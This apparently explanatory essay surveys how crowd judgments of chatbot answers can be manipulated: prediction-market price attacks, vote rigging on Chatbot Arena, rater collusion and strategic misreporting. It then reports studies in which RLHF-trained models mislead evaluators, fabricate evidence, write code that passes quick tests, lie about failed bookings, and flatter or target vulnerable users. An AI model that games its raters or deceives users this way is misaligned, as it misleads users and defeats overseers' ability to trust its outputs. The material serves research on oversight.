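In a betting market, anyone with money can move the price. Hanson argues in *Rah Price Manipulators* that manipulators should make prices more accurate, because their losses attract better-informed traders. Suppose a contract on an error in a chatbot's answer trades at 80%, which is the right probability, and the liquidity parameter b is $100. Someone who wants the answer to pass pushes the price down to 20% and loses $83 on average. Whoever pushes it back up to 80% gains $83 on average. The further the manipulator moves the price, the more other people can expect to earn by finding out whether the answer is wrong.

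Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea modeled a market in which traders don't know what price a manipulator wants. Traders allow for the target they expect, so the expected target has no effect on the price on average. Greater uncertainty about the target can make the price more accurate, because it makes being well informed more profitable.

The argument holds only if informed traders have enough time and money. A trader who pushes the price back from 20% to 80% risks $139. If the developer audits only 1% of answers and multiplies b by 100 to compensate, as in the earlier example, the trader risks almost $14,000. The manipulator has to risk the same amount, but a company promoting its model is more likely to have it than a nurse who has spotted a wrong dose.

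Early laboratory tests supported Hanson. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes two of them. In one, some traders earned a bonus for a high price, and the other traders knew this and allowed for it. In the other, manipulators earned a bonus for misleading observers, but the observers' predictions were no less accurate. However, the manipulators in both experiments lost money on their own bad trades, which gave them a reason to hold back.

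Deck and colleagues removed that restraint. Their market had eight traders, each with a clue that was right two times out of three. A manipulator, who knew the truth and held a third of the money, earned more when observers bet on the wrong outcome and lost nothing from bad trades. Without manipulators, the average price correlated at 0.69 with the best estimate from all the clues, or at 0.59 when traders had more money. With manipulators, the correlation was 0.02.

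The design deliberately favored the manipulators, who had traded in an earlier session, while the ordinary traders were new. Each condition had only one group of traders. Deck and colleagues also found that traders' outstanding offers to buy and sell remained informative after prices no longer were. Hanson's software trades with everyone directly, so a market using it would have no such offers to consult.

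In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) gave traders only two minutes, closer to the time available for judging a chatbot's answer. One of three possible states was true. Four of the eight traders knew that one of the false states was false, and the other four knew that the second was false, so their combined information identified the true state. Without manipulators, the true state had the highest price in over 90% of markets. In other markets, two of the traders could profit by misleading four managers, who saw the prices and voted on what to do. The true state had the highest price in 75% of these markets when everyone knew about the manipulators, and in 68% when the other participants knew only that there was an even chance of manipulation.

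The managers could take a safe 100 points or back one of the states and win or lose 400. Always following prices that were right 68% of the time would still have earned them 144 points on average. Yet the managers often ignored the prices or voted against them, and earned less than they would have by always taking the safe option. Even when there were no manipulators, suspicion made them miss out on 37% of what they could have gained. An attacker may therefore succeed without moving the price, if the developer stops acting on it.

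### How long a false price lasts

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger test on Manifold, a play-money site where users could convert winnings into donations to charity. In each of 817 markets, they randomly chose whether to bet the price up by five percentage points, bet it down by five, or do nothing. The gap between the raised and lowered prices started at 10 points and was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders had by then undone only 44% of the manipulation.

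Some markets recovered faster than others. This is how much of the manipulation traders had undone after a week:

| Feature of the market | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| The same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |

Only the difference for recent trading was significant at the 5% level. These features were not randomly assigned, so something else may have made the markets resistant.

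The markets were cheap to move. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any that would have cost more than about $2 to shift by five points, and the average market had 27 traders. However, they saw the same pattern in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, where they spent about $16 per bet. Prices there seemed to recover somewhat faster, but the sample was too small to be sure.

In their model, false prices last for two reasons. Cautious traders won't risk enough money to undo the whole change, and some traders treat the new price as evidence that someone has new information. In a simulation with 11 traders who didn't learn from the price, the price still recovered by only about 40%. A five-point change is also plausible, whereas a much larger one might have aroused suspicion.

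Recovery can be faster when the question is familiar. Rasooly and Rozzi cite a 1998 racetrack experiment in which Colin Camerer placed bets on particular horses and canceled them about 12 minutes later. The effect of the bets seems to have vanished within 20 minutes.

Even that is far too slow for a market on one chatbot answer, which might last less than a minute. Such a market would also have few traders and no trading history, so it would probably be among the easiest to manipulate. An attacker could wait until the last moment, when nobody else has time to respond. Suppose the developer blocks an answer if the market price of an error is above 50%. With b at $100 and an accurate price of 60%, an attacker who lowers the price to 49% at the last second loses $2.43 on average. If the accurate price is 80%, the average loss is about $20.

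The developer could make it harder to push the price down by reading the price at a secret, random moment, or by averaging it over the life of the market. The attacker would then have to keep the price down throughout and lose money to everyone who corrected it. The Metaculus result suggests another defense: showing traders an independent panel's estimate so that they rely less on the market's own price.

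### Rigging votes with extra accounts

To rig a vote, an attacker mainly needs accounts. The best-studied target is Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two randomly chosen models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names and uses the vote to update a ranking based on the Bradley–Terry formula. A high rank brings publicity, so developers have a motive to cheat.

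*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that models are easy to recognize even when their names are hidden until after the vote, so participants can still vote for a favorite. Every model tested gave its own name or its maker's in more than 90% of replies to "Who are you?" The Arena discards votes on answers that contain such names, so the researchers also trained simple programs to recognize models by the words in their answers. With the best prompts, these programs were right more than 95% of the time for most models.

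The researchers then simulated an attack using the Arena's records of about 1.7 million real votes. Moving the second-placed model into first place took 696 dishonest votes, and moving the fifth-placed model there took 3,127. A model near the bottom of the table, with fewer genuine votes, could rise four places with 381. But the attacker could vote only when the chosen model happened to come up, so casting the 696 votes took about 45,000 prompts.

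*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can use every comparison to promote a model, even comparisons that don't include it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a model's score depends on how strong its opponents are. If model A often beats model B, a vote for B against a third model therefore raises A's score too. In simulations, this method improved models' ranks with only hundreds of dishonest votes. That count includes every comparison the attacker takes part in, so it should be compared with the 45,000 prompts in the other study.

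The Arena already had bot detection, limits on each user's activity and a system for spotting malicious users. In early 2025 it was adding logins and tests to tell people from software, and it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. With no defenses, the first attack would cost about $440, mostly for training the recognition programs. If the Arena refused repeated prompts, the attacker would have to train a new program for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, so 45,000 prompts would cost $99,000. But refusing repeated prompts wouldn't stop the company that made the model, which could recognize the model's answers from its records or a hidden watermark.

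The Arena could also look for users with unusual voting patterns. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* finds that this catches attackers who vote at random when their target isn't involved, but not those who follow the published ranking. Adding random errors to the published ranking exposes the second group too, because they copy the errors, but it also makes the ranking less accurate for honest readers.

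Rigging the verdict on a single answer would take far fewer votes than rigging a leaderboard. The 696 dishonest votes added 3.5% to the second-placed model's total of about 20,000. A single answer might have only 11 ratings, so six accounts could form a majority if people can choose which answers to rate.

### When raters act together

Assigning raters at random stops attackers from choosing to rate the same answer, so they need a large share of the whole pool to change many results. Suppose each honest rater catches a faulty answer 60% of the time and each attacker always approves it. With no attackers, a majority of 11 independent raters catches 75% of faulty answers. That falls to 68% if one rater in 20 is an attacker, 45% if one in five is, and 25% if one in three is.

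Peer-scored payments can help such a group recruit. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which subtracts agreement on different outputs, honest raters in the earlier example earned 6.5 cents per dollar at stake. If a third of the raters secretly agree to flag answers by first letter, they don't have to read the answers, and they can choose letters that flag the usual 26%. Two members of the group always agree on the same answer, so each earns 38.5 cents when the developer compares them. When a member is compared with an honest rater, neither earns anything on average. Members therefore average about 12.8 cents and honest raters 4.3 cents. Joining pays more than rating honestly once the group includes about one rater in seven.

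Replication Markets asked people to predict whether published studies would replicate, first in surveys and then in a market. It paid survey participants using surrogate scoring rules, the method in which Liu and colleagues correct each peer's report for likely errors. In theory, defeating this method takes a lot of coordination. In the eighth round, the organizers discovered a coordinated attack that accounted for about a third of the surveys. The attack would have changed some forecasts and won some prizes, but both effects would have been smaller than the organizers had feared.

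A developer can look for raters who agree too often. In the example, two honest raters agree on 68% of answers, while two members of the group agree on all of them. A more careful group would sometimes disagree to avoid detection, and would lose some payments by doing so. The developer can also mix in answers with known errors. This check is harder to evade, because a group that flags by first letter will miss most of those answers.

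### Deciding who wins the bet

Bettors can also manipulate the decision about which bets to pay. Holders of UMA tokens vote to settle disputed bets on Polymarket, and those who vote with the minority lose a small part of their stakes to the majority. This rewards them for matching the majority, much like players of the ESP Game. But votes count in proportion to tokens, so a few large holders can outweigh everyone else, and they may also have bet on the result.

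Suppose bets are settled by a vote of token holders, the tokens are worth $20 million, and one person owns $11 million of them. This person spends $500,000 on contracts for an outcome that plainly didn't happen, at 5 cents each, then votes that it did. The contracts pay $10 million. Even if the scandal halves the token price, costing the attacker $5.5 million, the attacker still makes a $4 million profit. Smaller holders who expect the attack can avoid the penalty for voting against the majority by voting the same way. The vote is therefore safe only if the bets that depend on it are small compared with the value of the tokens.

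When a question is ambiguous, an attacker can vote dishonestly without appearing to. In the dispute over whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit, for example, someone could have simply voted for the more profitable answer. Whether a chatbot's answer is "misleading" is at least as open to argument.

An AI developer would more likely rely on expert auditors, who don't vote with tokens but might take a bribe. With b at $100, a trader who moves the price of an error from 80% to 1% gains $160 if the auditor then finds no error. If the developer audits 1% of answers and raises b to $10,000, the gain is $16,000, though the trader has to put up about $44,000. Random audits therefore increase the incentive to bribe an auditor. The developer could have two auditors check each answer separately and hide the prices from both.

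People who work on the model can also change the outcome they are betting on. An employee who has bet that a new version will fail its audit gains by leaving a fault in place, while one who has bet on success has an extra reason to fix it. These effects won't necessarily cancel out, so a market among staff may change the chance of failure it is supposed to estimate.

### Raters who exaggerate

Raters can influence a model without fake accounts or accomplices. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review research showing that preference training often acts as a voting rule called the Borda count, even when its designers didn't intend to choose a rule. An answer earns a point each time a rater places it above another answer. Here three raters each rank four answers:

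| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, honest | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Rater 1, dishonest | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| New total | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

If everyone is honest, B wins. Rater 1 makes A win by pretending that B is the worst answer, even though both other raters prefer B. A reward model would learn the same order from these rankings, because Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their number of wins when raters compare every pair equally often.

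Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two raters who care about different qualities. One answer has some of both qualities and is worth 0.5 to each rater. The other is worth 0.75 to the first rater and nothing to the second. If both raters report honestly, the balanced answer has the higher total, 1 to 0.75. But the first rater can get the other answer chosen by claiming to dislike the quality that the second rater wants.

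The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result in voting theory, severely limits a developer's options for a rule under which lying never helps. If a rule involves no chance and can produce at least three outcomes, someone can sometimes gain by lying unless one fixed person always decides. Even with chance, a rule under which lying never helps can do little more than pick at random between letting one person decide and limiting the choice to two fixed outcomes.

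Suppose each of three raters has a favorite answer that is worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the others, while a compromise is worth 0.95 to each of them, or 2.85 in total. If one rater decides, whether permanently or by lot, that rater picks their own favorite and the total is 1. As the compromise gets closer to being worth 1 to everyone, the best possible total approaches 3, so letting one rater decide achieves only about a third of it. This is the source of the paper's limit of 1/k for k raters. Resisting lies can therefore mean giving up the compromises that make pooling preferences worthwhile.

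Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the theorem by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behavior independently. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature, then uses the median. Suppose two raters value safety warnings at +1 and a third values them at −1.5. The sum is +0.5, so a model trained on the sum adds warnings. The third rater can prevent this by exaggerating to −3, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means choosing the answer without warnings 95% of the time instead of 82%. The median is +1 in both cases, so exaggerating doesn't affect a model trained on the median.

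The median also ignores sincere strong feelings. If warnings really are worth −5 to the third rater, perhaps because they make the chatbot unusable with a screen reader, the median rule would add them even though the raters would be better off overall without them.

The protection against lying is only approximate, because the developer must estimate preferences from a limited number of comparisons. The proven limit on what a liar can gain halves when each rater makes four times as many comparisons. The comparisons must also cover every kind of behavior that a lie might produce, not just the behavior the developer wants.

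Adding raters brings the median closer to the average preference, but it also makes the method more sensitive to errors in the estimates. According to the formula, if the number of raters doubles, each rater must make four times as many comparisons to offset this, which is eight times as many in total.

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method approaches the best possible result with enough raters and comparisons. This assumes that the median preference approaches the average, which is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the average. The assumption fails in the screen reader example. If a third of all raters felt that strongly, the median would still favor warnings no matter how many people took part.

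Some features also can't be adjusted independently. For example, an answer can't easily become both shorter and more detailed. The guarantee covers only a rater who lies alone. Suppose one rater badly wants warnings, another badly wants jokes, each mildly dislikes what the other wants, and a third dislikes both. If all three rate honestly, the median rating is against both features. If the first two agree to rate both features favorably, the model adds both.

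## When the model learns to win the crowd over

When a developer trains a model on raters' verdicts, approved answers become more common, including those that people approved by mistake. By contrast, if a thousand people in a survey overestimate the population of Australia, the population stays the same. Unlike a human attacker, a model can learn to mislead raters without intending to, because training reinforces whatever earned approval.

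### More raters, same weakness

Suppose a careful answer deserves 7 points out of 10, and a confident answer with a mistake deserves 6. Every rater gives the confident answer 2 extra points for its tone, so on average it wins by 1 point. Each rater also makes random errors of their own, so the gap between one rater's two scores has a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Raters | Standard deviation of the average gap | Chance that the confident answer wins |
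|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 points | 63% |
| 9 | 1 point | 84% |
| 100 | 0.3 points | over 99.9% |

Adding raters removes the random errors but not the 2 points for tone. The developer gets a more precise measure of which answer people like, which may not be the better one. The earlier formula for the effective number of raters doesn't capture this problem, because it describes errors that raters share on a particular answer but that cancel out over many answers. A general liking for confidence doesn't cancel out, however many answers are rated.

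Training can turn a slight bias into a large change in behavior. In an illustration from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, stressful working conditions affect a fifth of ratings and make those ratings 15 percentage points more likely to favor a soothing answer. Overall preference then moves from 50% to 53%, however many raters there are. (These numbers are hypothetical.) Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the soothing answer gains 0.12 points of reward, and ideal training would multiply its odds by

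e^(0.12/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the model originally gave soothing answers 20% of the time, and the answers differ in no other way that affects reward, the share rises to 45% when λ is 0.1 and to 73% when λ is 0.05.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the same process for sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. The paper proves that training increases sycophancy exactly when answers that agree with a mistaken user have a higher average reward than answers that correct the user, where the average gives extra weight to the highest scores. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the proof already assumes an unlimited supply.

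To measure how often reward models favor sycophantic answers, researchers added a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

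Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from answers that agree with the user to keep sycophancy at its original level. But the penalty should apply only to agreement with a mistaken user, so the developer has to know when the user is wrong.

### Approval without accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs, tasks for which they had correct answers or thorough tests. For the questions, they trained one reward model on people's ratings of similar answers and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked code in a pilot study.

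The researchers then had 35 people judge the passage answers and 10 judge the programs, without telling them which outputs came from a trained model. Evaluators had three minutes for a passage question and ten for a program.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
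| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the models' accuracy barely improved. The evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, or slightly more, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. They also wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own quick tests.

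Most evaluators became less accurate, including 71% and 76% of them in the two passage experiments and 90% in the programming one. Pooling their verdicts might have made things worse. In the first experiment, if 11 evaluators had judged each answer independently and all wrong answers had been equally convincing, a majority would have approved 27% of wrong answers before training and 85% afterwards. Real answers vary in how convincing they are, so the actual change would be smaller. For programs, the same calculation gives a rise from 7% to 44%. A majority would still have done slightly better than one evaluator on these, because evaluators approved wrong programs less than half the time.

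### Feedback from the person in the conversation

A model usually has no information about a paid rater, but users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on approval from users simulated by other language models. As a booking assistant, the trained model claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

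In a further test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded that encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no change. When the researchers used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of their trips.

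Outside raters would help with some of these failures. Almost anyone reading the therapy conversations would object to a chatbot that encourages drug use, so a panel would outvote the few people who approve. But a panel that sees only the conversation can't tell that a booking failed, no matter how many raters it has. The raters would need to see the system's records.

Simulated users can't show how many real people would reward such behavior. The best-known case with real users is the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, described at the start. According to OpenAI, the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".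 It now plans to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when a user trial goes well.

### What newer data show

Anthropic's users also seem to like some answers that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to examine more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated. It looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs or take over personal decisions, for instance by confirming a user's story of being persecuted or writing every message to a romantic partner. These conversations received a thumbs-up more often than average.

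This doesn't prove that users prefer such answers, because nobody knows how they would have rated a more challenging reply. Severe cases were also rare, with even the most common type appearing in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations. When the researchers used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among Claude's answers to 360 test prompts, this neither increased nor reduced the problem much. Other training signals may therefore offset some of what users reward.

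Researchers at Meta found less bias than the usual account of sycophancy suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI model grade how strongly answers in three collections of human comparisons agreed with the user. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

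| Source of the comparisons | All claims by users | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, playing users | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena voters | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement arose when the user was right, when a good model should agree too. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is more worrying. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward sycophancy more than independent raters do, because they may share the mistake in the prompt. The figure would fit that conjecture, but the three collections also differ in their questions and instructions, so the gap may have other causes.

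Ratings aren't the only source of sycophancy. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, without further training.

### Paying later and choosing better raters

Paying raters according to a later audit, as in Buterin's proposal, discourages hasty approval but doesn't help with mistakes they can't find in the time they have. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators judging answers to questions about a passage earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, and the trained models still fooled them.

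An audit is more useful if the developer also trains the model on the auditor's verdicts. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the model became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. But if the auditor shares the raters' blind spots, the model will learn to exploit those instead.

A cheaper option is to ask users for a second rating later. The Claude data suggest that this would catch regret but miss false beliefs. Users gave low ratings when they said they regretted acting on the AI's advice, often by sending a message it had written. They gave above-average ratings when they had adopted a false belief, which most of them still held.

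The surprisingly popular rule, which asks raters what others will miss, can expose an error that a minority recognizes but not one that no rater recognizes. The truth-serum training tested by Mytsyk and colleagues has the same limit. Training a model on the surprisingly popular rule's verdicts could even make unrecognized errors a larger share of its errors, because the model would lose reward for inventing a court case that 20% of raters recognize as false but not for inventing one that fools them all.

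Expert raters make fewer mistakes out of ignorance. OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem that its users had missed, although they didn't explicitly identify it as sycophancy. Expertise helps less when a wrong answer passes an expert's usual checks. In the 2024 experiment, the people evaluating programs were experienced in Python, yet nine of the ten became less accurate. Removing inconsistent raters, as Ghafouri and colleagues did, reduces carelessness but can still leave raters who consistently prefer a confident tone.

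Opposing arguments help when raters make mistakes because they have heard only one side. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people judged claims more accurately after reading a debate. Debate should work best when a critic can point to something raters can check, such as a quotation that isn't in the passage or an input that crashes the program. It won't help if the false argument is more convincing. If a developer trains the critics to win, they may learn to exploit the same weaknesses in the raters.

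### Correcting for what raters believe

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a way to learn from mistaken ratings. It describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, so ordinary training rewarded the wrong movement. A developer who knew that the raters believed they were seeing a grasp could have rewarded grasping instead.

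Their theory treats a rating as a sum over the features that a rater cares about:

rating = Σ (how far the rater believes the feature is present) × (how much the rater values it)

The true value of an answer is the same sum, but with the features that are actually present.

Suppose raters care about correctness and clarity, and believe every clear answer is correct. They give clear answers 5 points, but the developer can't tell how many of those points are for correctness. If they also give 4 points to an unclear answer they believe is correct, the developer can work out that correctness is worth 4 points and clarity 1. A clear but wrong answer should therefore get 1 point, not 5.

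Lang and Forré prove that the developer can recover the true values if the raters' beliefs cover enough different combinations of features. Showing the same clear answers to more raters with the same beliefs wouldn't help, but showing them a clumsy answer would. The developer can describe beliefs in different terms from the raters', as long as a linear formula can translate between the two descriptions. They suggest that a language model's internal representations might supply a suitable description, but they haven't tested this.

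The method corrects for raters' shared false beliefs only when the developer's model of the raters captures them. It also reveals only what raters value, so the developer still needs another way to find out whether a particular answer is correct.

### Which tricks work on a crowd

A diverse crowd should be harder to fool than one person, because a trick that works on one rater may fail on another. Williams and colleagues note that when a model knows nothing about its raters, it can learn only tricks that work on average. Qiu and colleagues argue similarly that in peer prediction, a large and varied pool makes lies aimed at particular individuals unprofitable. The small preference for agreement among annotators in five countries is at least consistent with this.

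A persuasive answer takes no more effort to show to a hundred people than to one. With more ratings, the reward model also predicts more accurately what most people will fall for.

Both arguments can be right, because pooling judgments changes which tricks succeed. Suppose one trick fools 30% of people and another fools 65%. With a single rater, the second works about twice as often as the first. With a majority vote of 11 independent raters, the first works 8% of the time and the second 85%. The panel rarely falls for the first trick, but training on its verdicts favors the second more strongly than training on a single rater's verdicts would.

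The developer could make better use of the crowd's diversity by sending an answer to an expert whenever even one rater objects. The trick that fools 65% of people would then get past all 11 raters less than 1% of the time. But if each rater wrongly objects to 10% of sound answers, the expert would also have to review 69% of those.
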